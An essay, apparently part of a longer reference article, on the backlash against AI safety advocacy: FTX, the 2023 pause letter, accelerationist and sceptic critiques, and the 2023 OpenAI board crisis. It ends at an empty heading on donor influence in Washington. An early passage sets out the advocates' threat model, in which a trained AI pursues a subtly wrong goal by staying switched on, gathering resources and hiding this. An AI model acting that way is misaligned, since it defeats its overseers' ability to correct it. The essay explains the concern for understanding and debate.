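# The backlash against AI safety advocacy and its effect on how safety concerns are received

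## Who the AI safety advocates and their opponents are

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for measures against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Before 2023, few people outside Silicon Valley and a handful of universities had heard of them. In the spring of that year, famous scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed warnings of this risk, politicians began to listen, and a backlash started. Some opponents argued about what AI can do. Others attacked the people giving the warnings. Their usual insult became "doomer", and they described the advocates as a cult, as lobbyists for a few rich donors, or as cover for companies that wanted rules their competitors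 could not afford.

### What the advocates fear and ask for

Fear of machines taking control predates the AI safety movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that more capable machines would bring the "dominance of the machine" nearer. The present argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems, adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well, rather than writing out the behaviour they want. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what goals (if any) the training has instilled. Staying switched on and acquiring money, computing power or influence would help with nearly any goal, so a capable enough system whose goal differed slightly from the intended one would have reason to do those things and to hide that it was doing them. If it planned better than people do,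 they might not be able to correct it and try again, as they could with a less capable system.

Advocates call the technical side of this problem "alignment". They also worry that people might deliberately use AI to cause harm. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff on the movement's history, lists biological weapons, cyberwarfare and mass manipulation alongside rogue systems. Someone can take the risk of biological weapons seriously and still think rogue systems are science fiction.

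AI safety advocates differ in their demands as well as their fears. Most want more safety research, outside testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and legal liability for harm. Some want development to stop until somebody solves alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of this second group, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that states should enforce an international ban, even if that meant an airstrike on a data centre that broke it. Opponents have quoted the airstrike remark ever since, often without mentioning the international ban.

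### How the field grew, and who paid for it

Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up AI development. Campos and Schiff say it changed its aim in 2005, after its staff concluded that a machine smarter than people might destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wider public. A subculture of self-described "rationalists" formed around Yudkowsky's writings and a shared blog, LessWrong. They favored stating explicit probabilities and following arguments to uncomfortable conclusions.

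AI safety advocacy got much of its money from effective altruism (EA), a movement that took its name in 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the movement's early giving went to causes such as malaria nets. But if you rank causes by expected benefit and count future generations, even a small cut in the chance of extinction outranks almost everything else. The view that the far future should weigh this heavily is called longtermism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began an AI risk programme in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's count. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another large donor. In the autumn of 2023, journalists started to investigate what such donors were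 paying for in Washington.

A few very rich people paid for most of the field, but the sums were small next to the industry's. Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI in early 2023 was $10 billion. The safety movement has always had ties to the AI companies, and people inside the movement were the first to criticize those ties as too close. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first investor, Peter Thiel. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI, then left and started a competitor, Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which some safety advocates still regard as a disaster because they think it helped start the race they wanted to prevent.

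Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student could join a reading group and eventually get a job at an AI company, having met mostly people who shared the same premises. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that in building their own intellectual world, these researchers left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

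### FTX

The collapse of FTX badly damaged effective altruism before the general public had heard much about AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange, was the movement's most famous donor. His Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. That November, FTX went bankrupt with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and the fund dissolved. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

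The essay *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the drop in expected giving to long-term causes at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The damage to effective altruism's reputation is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money to give away, a career path that effective altruists recommended, and he explained his willingness to take risks in their language of expected value. Critics could therefore present his fraud as a consequence of the philosophy, even though the movement's leaders condemned him and said he had betrayed it.

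### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Tallinn had co-founded the institute with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Fortune (2023) noted that it was by then among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories would not, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to agree on safety protocols. The letter's longer-term requests were new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability and public money for safety research. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*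 (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, or to products already on the market.

More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. No major laboratory paused. Musk registered his own AI company that same month, which did not help the letter's reputation.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the second document, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. They included Bengio and his fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, along with Amodei, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman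 of OpenAI. OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, in a crisis that many blamed on effective altruists.

The executives' names made the statement more persuasive but also open to suspicion, because they were warning that their own product might kill everyone while continuing to build it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, raised the possibility in the rest of its headline that this was a marketing ploy.

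### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement whose members think AI should advance as fast as possible. A pseudonymous user, "Beff Jezos", announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name was a joke about effective altruism, which the founders said they had wanted to "troll", according to a transcript on diyhpl.us, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

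The theory behind e/acc is more serious than its joking presentation. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, the founders argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are successive ways of doing this. They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it. Regulators, they argue, suppress variance and work from models far too simple for the economy they are trying to steer, so it is better to let many people try many things and let competition sort the results.

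Without the physics, this is a respectable argument about the limits of central planning. But the founders' appeal to physics runs into an old problem, because what the universe favours does not settle what anyone ought to want. One commenter on the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her nutrients belong to the ecosystem. The argument from variance also relies on trial and error, which works only if someone is left to try again, and safety advocates doubt that anyone would be. Some accelerationists do not deny that machines may replace humanity, and the *Notes* declare no particular allegiance to biological life.

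Most sympathisers hold a simpler view. *What is up with e/acc*, a post on LessWrong, describes people who like new technology, expect it to lengthen lives, and see a ban on AI much as they would a ban on penicillin. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen (2023) argued that growth is the source of nearly everything good, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that slowing AI allows deaths it would have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

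Delaying AI does real harm, and rough arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a six-month pause would delay this by six months. The pause would then lead to 3 million deaths. Since 8 billion people are alive, it would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 3 million in 8 billion, or about 1 in 2,700. People who put the danger at several per cent and think a pause would remove even a small fraction of it should therefore want the pause, while Andreessen's anger makes sense for those who think the danger is vanishingly small or that a pause would achieve nothing.

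Andreessen's manifesto has a section on "the enemy", which lists existential risk among ideas he considered bad, along with sustainability, trust and safety, and tech ethics, and traces many of them to communism. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that his case would have been powerful if he had stopped before the list. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that an optimist works on the risks instead of treating them as the enemy. Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's AI forum the following week, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

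### The scientific sceptics

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so his dissent was hard to attribute to ignorance. He argued that the desire to dominate comes from our history as social animals and need not accompany intelligence. He thought the language models of 2023 had little understanding of the physical world and could not really plan. He expected human-level AI to need different designs, and he expected engineers to build in limits as they developed them, much as they made jet engines safe through decades of building and improving them.

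Safety advocates reply that their argument requires only that an AI have a goal that resources would help it achieve, not that it wish to dominate. The comparison with jet engines, like the accelerationists' appeal to variance, raises the question of whether people can learn from the first serious failure. LeCun's claim about planning described the systems of that year, and sceptics have to make the case again for each new generation. Still, his position is about machines, so better knowledge of them could in principle confirm or refute it.

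### Open-source developers and startup investors

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve an interest group, here usually large AI companies seeking rules that rivals cannot afford to follow. It can happen without a conspiracy, because an audit costs about the same for any company, and a requirement that a company with billions of dollars can easily afford would put a ten-person startup out of business. When Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models, investors in smaller firms took it as an incumbent's request for protection from competitors.

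Open-source developers face a further problem because they can't recall a model or monitor its use once they have published its weights (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download and alter. They argue that a law holding them responsible for every later use would amount to a ban. They add that published models let outsiders look for flaws, and that without such models a few companies would control a technology everyone depends on.

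Andreessen had set out the general theory in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Economists call it "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States: believers who thought alcohol wicked, and smugglers who sold it. The believers supply the moral case for a law, and the smugglers profit from it. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to tame banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger, though one such case does not show that the law caused the growth. A merit of the theory, which Andreessen himself pointed out, is that it holds even when the Baptists are right.

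### AI ethics scholars

The last group, AI ethics scholars, agrees with safety advocates that AI companies need restraint. These scholars study harms that are already here, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, surveillance, and the treatment of workers. They object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that every other problem looks trivial next to a real possibility of human extinction, and funding shifts accordingly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) observes that frontier developers design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected. A company that gets to define safety as the prevention of a future catastrophe may escape questions about its recent conduct.

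Some critics go further, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas back to eugenics through a family of ideologies they label "TESCREAL", which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The argument about attention and power does not depend on this history. Its weak point is the claim that safety work "diverts" resources, because Open Philanthropy's spending shows what one foundation cared about, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias. Safety advocates also did not always present the two concerns as a choice. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to deal with at the same time. The first work cited in the pause letter is a paper Gebru co-wrote,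 but within days she and her co-authors published a reply accusing the letter's backers of ignoring the harm that companies were already doing.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits such criticism with pushing the safety field to include broader governance questions. In 2023, though, the two camps mostly saw each other as rivals, even as Andreessen listed both as enemies.

### Disputing a risk and charging a motive

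Each of these groups framed the issue for the public in a way that suggested what the problem was, who was to blame and what should be done. The advocates presented AI as a dangerous technology that called for caution. Andreessen said the danger was panic, and the ethics scholars said it was corporate power. These frames mix two kinds of statement that need to be tested differently.

In his June essay, Andreessen disputed a risk claim when he wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive. If he is right, the advocates' argument fails no matter who makes it. He also made a motive charge when he wrote that AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", which attacks their reasons for making a claim without arguing that the claim is false. He knew the difference, since he had conceded earlier in the essay that impugning motives was not enough.

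AI safety advocates can have the motives their critics accuse them of and still be right about the risk. A man who sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but houses do burn down. The accusation can still weaken the advocates' testimony. If you believe in a danger only because experts say it exists, it matters how likely they would be to say so if it didn't. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply your prior odds of the danger by the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not. For people who would give the warning in either case, that ratio is 1, so their warning gives you no reason to raise or lower your odds.

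The charge of regulatory capture is also partly about motives, but anyone can check part of it by reading a proposed rule and working out who would have to comply and at what cost. Both sides have interests at stake. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so; the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* noted Meta's absence from the signatures. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he closed his June essay by promising that it would back as many AI engineers as it could. His financial interest is a reason to treat his reassurances with some skepticism, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can have goals.

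## The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 and the charge of a coup

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board. Two of those four directors had close ties to effective altruism, and the board gave almost no reasons for its decision, so many people in Silicon Valley concluded that AI safety advocates had tried to take over or wreck the most important company in the industry. The directors' reasons came out over the next two and a half years, partly in testimony under oath. They concerned Altman's honesty with the board much more than the risk that AI might kill everyone, although the two subjects are hard to separate completely.

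### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Building one would cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. The directors had a duty to the mission, and the independent directors held no shares. Days before the firing, VentureBeat noted that the board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

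Microsoft had committed $13 billion on these terms without getting a board seat. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that same month that OpenAI deserved more trust than Meta because a nonprofit owned it. Altman also cited the structure as a reason for trust when he toured the world warning about AI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* recalled the remark after the board had tried to fire him.

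Three of the board's nine members had left that year. The six who remained were Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three directors from outside the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The departures reduced the number of votes needed to remove Altman from five to four, so Sutskever and the three outside directors were enough to do it.

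### Five days in November

Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call at noon on the Friday, and the board told him on the call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him. Microsoft's executives had learned of the plan only moments before the public did.

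Altman's allies spent the weekend negotiating for his return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned, according to Fortune (2023). They wrote that the directors had undermined the company's mission and lacked the competence to oversee it. Nearly the whole staff eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who by then had publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing.

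The letter shows how badly the directors had misjudged their staff. It is weaker evidence of Altman's honesty, since most employees had no way of knowing what he had told the board. They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of up to $90 billion, which would have let many of them cash out, and the lead investor put the deal on hold after Altman was fired. Executives told the directors that the company would not survive without him, and Sutskever came to believe it.

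On Tuesday night the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a veteran technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

### Who called it a coup, and when

People called the firing a coup from the first day. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reported that Ron Conway, an investor and friend of Altman's, posted on Friday evening that this was "a Board coup" unlike anything since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. SiliconANGLE also used the word in a headline that day, *AI coup* (2023). When employees described the firing to Sutskever as a coup at a staff meeting, he said he could see why they chose the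 word but disagreed. *OpenAI*, a roundup of the weekend's reporting by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

Conway thought the board had treated a founder disgracefully, a complaint that had nothing to do with effective altruism. An ideological version spread over the weekend, largely through supporters of e/acc. Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, told "Doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everybody was now ready to throw them out of polite company. The account "Beff Jezos", which had launched e/acc, replied that this was always their plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert." Marc Andreessen reposted Parlmer's thread, according to Fortune (2023). On Saturday an investor's newsletter, *The Leaders of Movements*, said that "The Crusade of EA won a battle" but had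 not won the war. Another commentary, *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, described doomers, "decels" and effective altruists as sharing grandiosity and poor judgment, but conceded that not every director fitted the labels.

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, made the most quoted version of the charge on Monday. In an opinion article for The Information, he blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication for possibly setting back the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone. He also mocked Toner's job title. Khosla disclosed his stake in OpenAI, and the weekend's events had put the value of that stake in doubt.

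Newspapers and magazines picked up the theme within days. Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI and FTX both had links to effective altruism. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* attributed a "reactionary ideology" to each "member of the coup". The Free Press wrote of a "failed coup" launched by two supporters of effective altruism, and added that almost all of the 770 employees who had threatened to quit shared the e/acc mindset. That can't be right. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman only days earlier. People signed to save their jobs, their shares or their company, and some signed because colleagues kept calling them.

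Altman's own camp also called the firing a coup. Chris Lehane, a communications strategist who advised him that week, has insisted that rogue effective altruists carried out a coup. McCauley testified in 2026 that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Her testimony was secondhand, so it does not establish what either man said. It does suggest that employees may have heard this account before any other, because the board was telling them almost nothing.

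Some writers thought the real coup was Altman's return. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described rich men conspiring to weaken a nonprofit whose personnel decision they disliked, and counted the result as a victory for e/acc. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup* described a coup by the board and a counter-coup by Altman. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet made the reasons for the firing public, a point that hardly anyone else on either side considered.

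### The directors' ties to effective altruism

The critics were right that board members had ties to effective altruism. OpenAI had recently denied this, telling VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists" and that the outside directors dealt with the movement only to discuss AI safety or to offer an outsider's view. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published four days after the firing, shows that the ties were closer than OpenAI had said. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central organisations, and the philosopher William MacAskill, probably its best-known member, had listed her that year among its "senior figures". Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose grants funded her research centre at Georgetown. Both women were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another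 organisation linked to the movement.

Effective altruism has no membership list, so OpenAI's denial may have been true if neither woman called herself an effective altruist, but by any ordinary standard both belonged to the movement's circle. D'Angelo's connection was much weaker. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, but such links are common in Silicon Valley. Semafor called Sutskever's views on AI "generally sympathetic" to the movement, though he had reached them as a scientist who expected his own work to succeed.

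OpenAI's attitude to these connections changed once they became useful to it. When Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him to confirm that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy had been associated with Holden Karnofsky, that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and that she and her brother Dario were both at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

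### Why the directors fired him

OpenAI's directors had the right to fire Altman, and the company had publicized that right for years, so the firing was not a coup in the sense of taking power they had no right to. Showing that effective altruism was behind it would take more than a list of the directors' affiliations. They would have to have acted on their beliefs about AI risk, and most of the evidence suggests they had other reasons.

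The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board between December 2023 and March 2024, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

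There are reasons to be wary of this review. The directors who oversaw it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a short summary. People involved have since said that no full report was ever written. A company in OpenAI's position would also have liked a finding that safety was not the problem. But that finding did not help Altman, because it cleared the old directors of the charge his friends had been making against them. Shear, who had asked the directors for their reasons before taking the job, had also already written that they did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

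Toner gave her version of the firing in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to Toner, Altman lied to other directors in October 2023 to try to get her off the board, after she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said the directors were already discussing whether to fire him at the time. Toner was defending herself, and Hetzner still called her one of the "ringleaders" of a coup.

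The fullest evidence came from Sutskever. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, sued Altman and the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever for most of a day. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever had prepared at the independent directors' request. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed that he had believed this and had thought Altman should be fired. One of his examples was that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A second memo criticised Brockman.

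Sutskever's testimony is also the best argument against the claim that effective altruists plotted the firing. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He also thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. The indispensable fourth vote to fire Altman therefore came from someone who had been willing to remove one of the alleged plotters. His answers deserve some caution, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. But those interests gave him a reason to soften what he had written about Altman, and he stood by it.

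The former directors gave closely matching accounts when the case went before a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Newsday (2026) reported. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati, who had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, had no seat on the board and no known ties to effective altruism. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, recalled its "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors,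 though she works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Altman denied the general charge, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

The complaints in the memo, which was written for colleagues in the autumn of 2023 and never meant for publication, match what the same people said in 2026. Musk's lawyers picked this evidence because it hurt Altman, and several of the witnesses had fallen out with him or gone on to compete with him, but none of that explains why the accounts match.

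#### Where honesty and safety overlapped

Some of the alleged lies were about safety procedures. The memo has a section on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. Altman had apparently told Murati that the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought the model could skip the internal safety board. When she checked with Kwon, he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI has called the episode no big deal, and Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review in the end. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

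Schizer's point holds even for directors with no interest in existential risk. If the head of a drug company falsely told colleagues that the lawyers had waived a trial, the board would want to know, even if the drug worked. A director who believed that one of the company's later products could end civilisation would tolerate this even less. McCauley came close to saying this when she testified that the board's power to oversee the company was in doubt just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

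The directors' beliefs about AI probably affected how seriously they took Altman's behaviour. Nobody knows whether directors without those beliefs would have fired him on the same evidence, though Murati, who knew that evidence best, wanted him to stay.

### Secrecy, haste and the talks with Anthropic

The directors' conduct looked a lot like a plot. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought would "just find a way" to make the discussions "disappear". He agreed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Secrecy is hard to avoid when a board is thinking of removing a powerful chief executive, but it meant that Altman had no chance to answer the accusations before the directors acted on them.

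Some of the accusations in Sutskever's memo needed an answer, but he had not checked them all with the people he named. The memo claimed that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. Asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

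Then the directors failed to explain themselves. They had a long memo full of examples but published only one phrase. An internal company message soon added that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance", which left people wondering what the reason was. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* complained that the official explanations kept multiplying while the reason remained as confusing as on the first day. Murati herself pressed the directors for a fuller justification. They may have had legal reasons for saying so little and may have wanted to protect her, but their silence left Altman's friends to explain the firing to the public.

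One exchange that Sutskever recalled was particularly damaging to the directors. Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. She was right in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AGI go well should be willing to close its own laboratory if the laboratory is making things worse. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he did not think November 2023 was one of them. Hundreds of employees whose livelihoods were at stake were also unlikely to be persuaded by the argument.

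The talks with Anthropic are the critics' best evidence. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors and were excited about the idea, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks quickly ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has disputed his account.

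After firing Altman, the directors at least briefly considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic, a competitor whose founders had close personal ties to effective altruism. Anyone who already suspected a takeover would feel vindicated. But nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests that the idea came before the firing, and he said he had heard only speculation about earlier contact with Anthropic. By that weekend the directors needed someone who could run OpenAI if its staff walked out. The company's charter also promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and assist it, if the rival came close to building AGI first. A merger was therefore more compatible with OpenAI's founding documents than it would be with an ordinary company's, though trying to arrange one in a weekend would still have been reckless.

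### A poll taken the week after

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,238 registered voters online on 29 and 30 November. In its *New Poll*, 59% said the leadership chaos at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% said it reduced that need. The institute described effective accelerationists to respondents as believing that people should do everything possible to speed up AI and that the benefits of doing so outweigh the risks. After reading this, 13% of voters viewed them favourably and 65% unfavourably.

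The institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions and the description itself. The margin of error, 3.9 percentage points, is much smaller than the gaps of 46 and 52 points, but it covers only sampling error, not the effect of the wording. A description written by an accelerationist would have mentioned the diseases that AI might cure, and would almost certainly have drawn a more favorable response. The published results include no matching question about effective altruists or the directors. They suggest that voters did not take the week's events as an argument for leaving AI companies alone. They don't show whether voters had heard the claim that there was a coup, or whose side they took.

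### The movement's standing in the industry

Most people in Silicon Valley took Altman's side. Semafor called the backlash effective altruism's second major crisis in a year, after FTX, and judged that the movement's followers were more effective "on message boards than in boardrooms". Khosla was still critical in December, when he told Fortune (2023) that the directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He added that the risk of sentient AI killing people was not worth discussing, though the four directors' handling of the firing has no bearing on that risk.

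People who worked on safety inside OpenAI also felt the change. Rosie Campbell, who studied the risks of AGI there, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control future systems, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up his team, and then Campbell's at the end of the year. The failed firing does not explain all of this, because Leike had been complaining to the board about the company's priorities before it happened, and commercial pressure was growing anyway. But after November 2023 the board no longer had a majority likely to object.

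Many safety advocates drew a lesson about institutions from the episode. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," said Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, though he thought it was probably good that everyone now knew the board was powerless. In Europe, negotiators were arguing over the EU's AI Act at the time. France, Germany and Italy had proposed that same week to let the makers of the largest models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the turmoil at OpenAI as a reason for binding rules instead. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in *The Economist* the following spring, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

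While Altman was still negotiating his return, Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". Tallinn, who had put millions into AI startups and into nonprofits linked to effective altruism, said the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended".

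## The charge that wealthy donors captured AI policy in Washington

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman, the reporter Brendan Bordelon accused effective altruists of taking over AI policy in Washington. He reported that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a little-known nonprofit. By November 2025 the White House's AI adviser was complaining of a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". The charge is ideological capture, meaning that adherents of one belief system have taken control of an institution or a policy. The critics have most of their facts right, but those facts are better evidence of influence than of control.

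### Paid fellows in Congress

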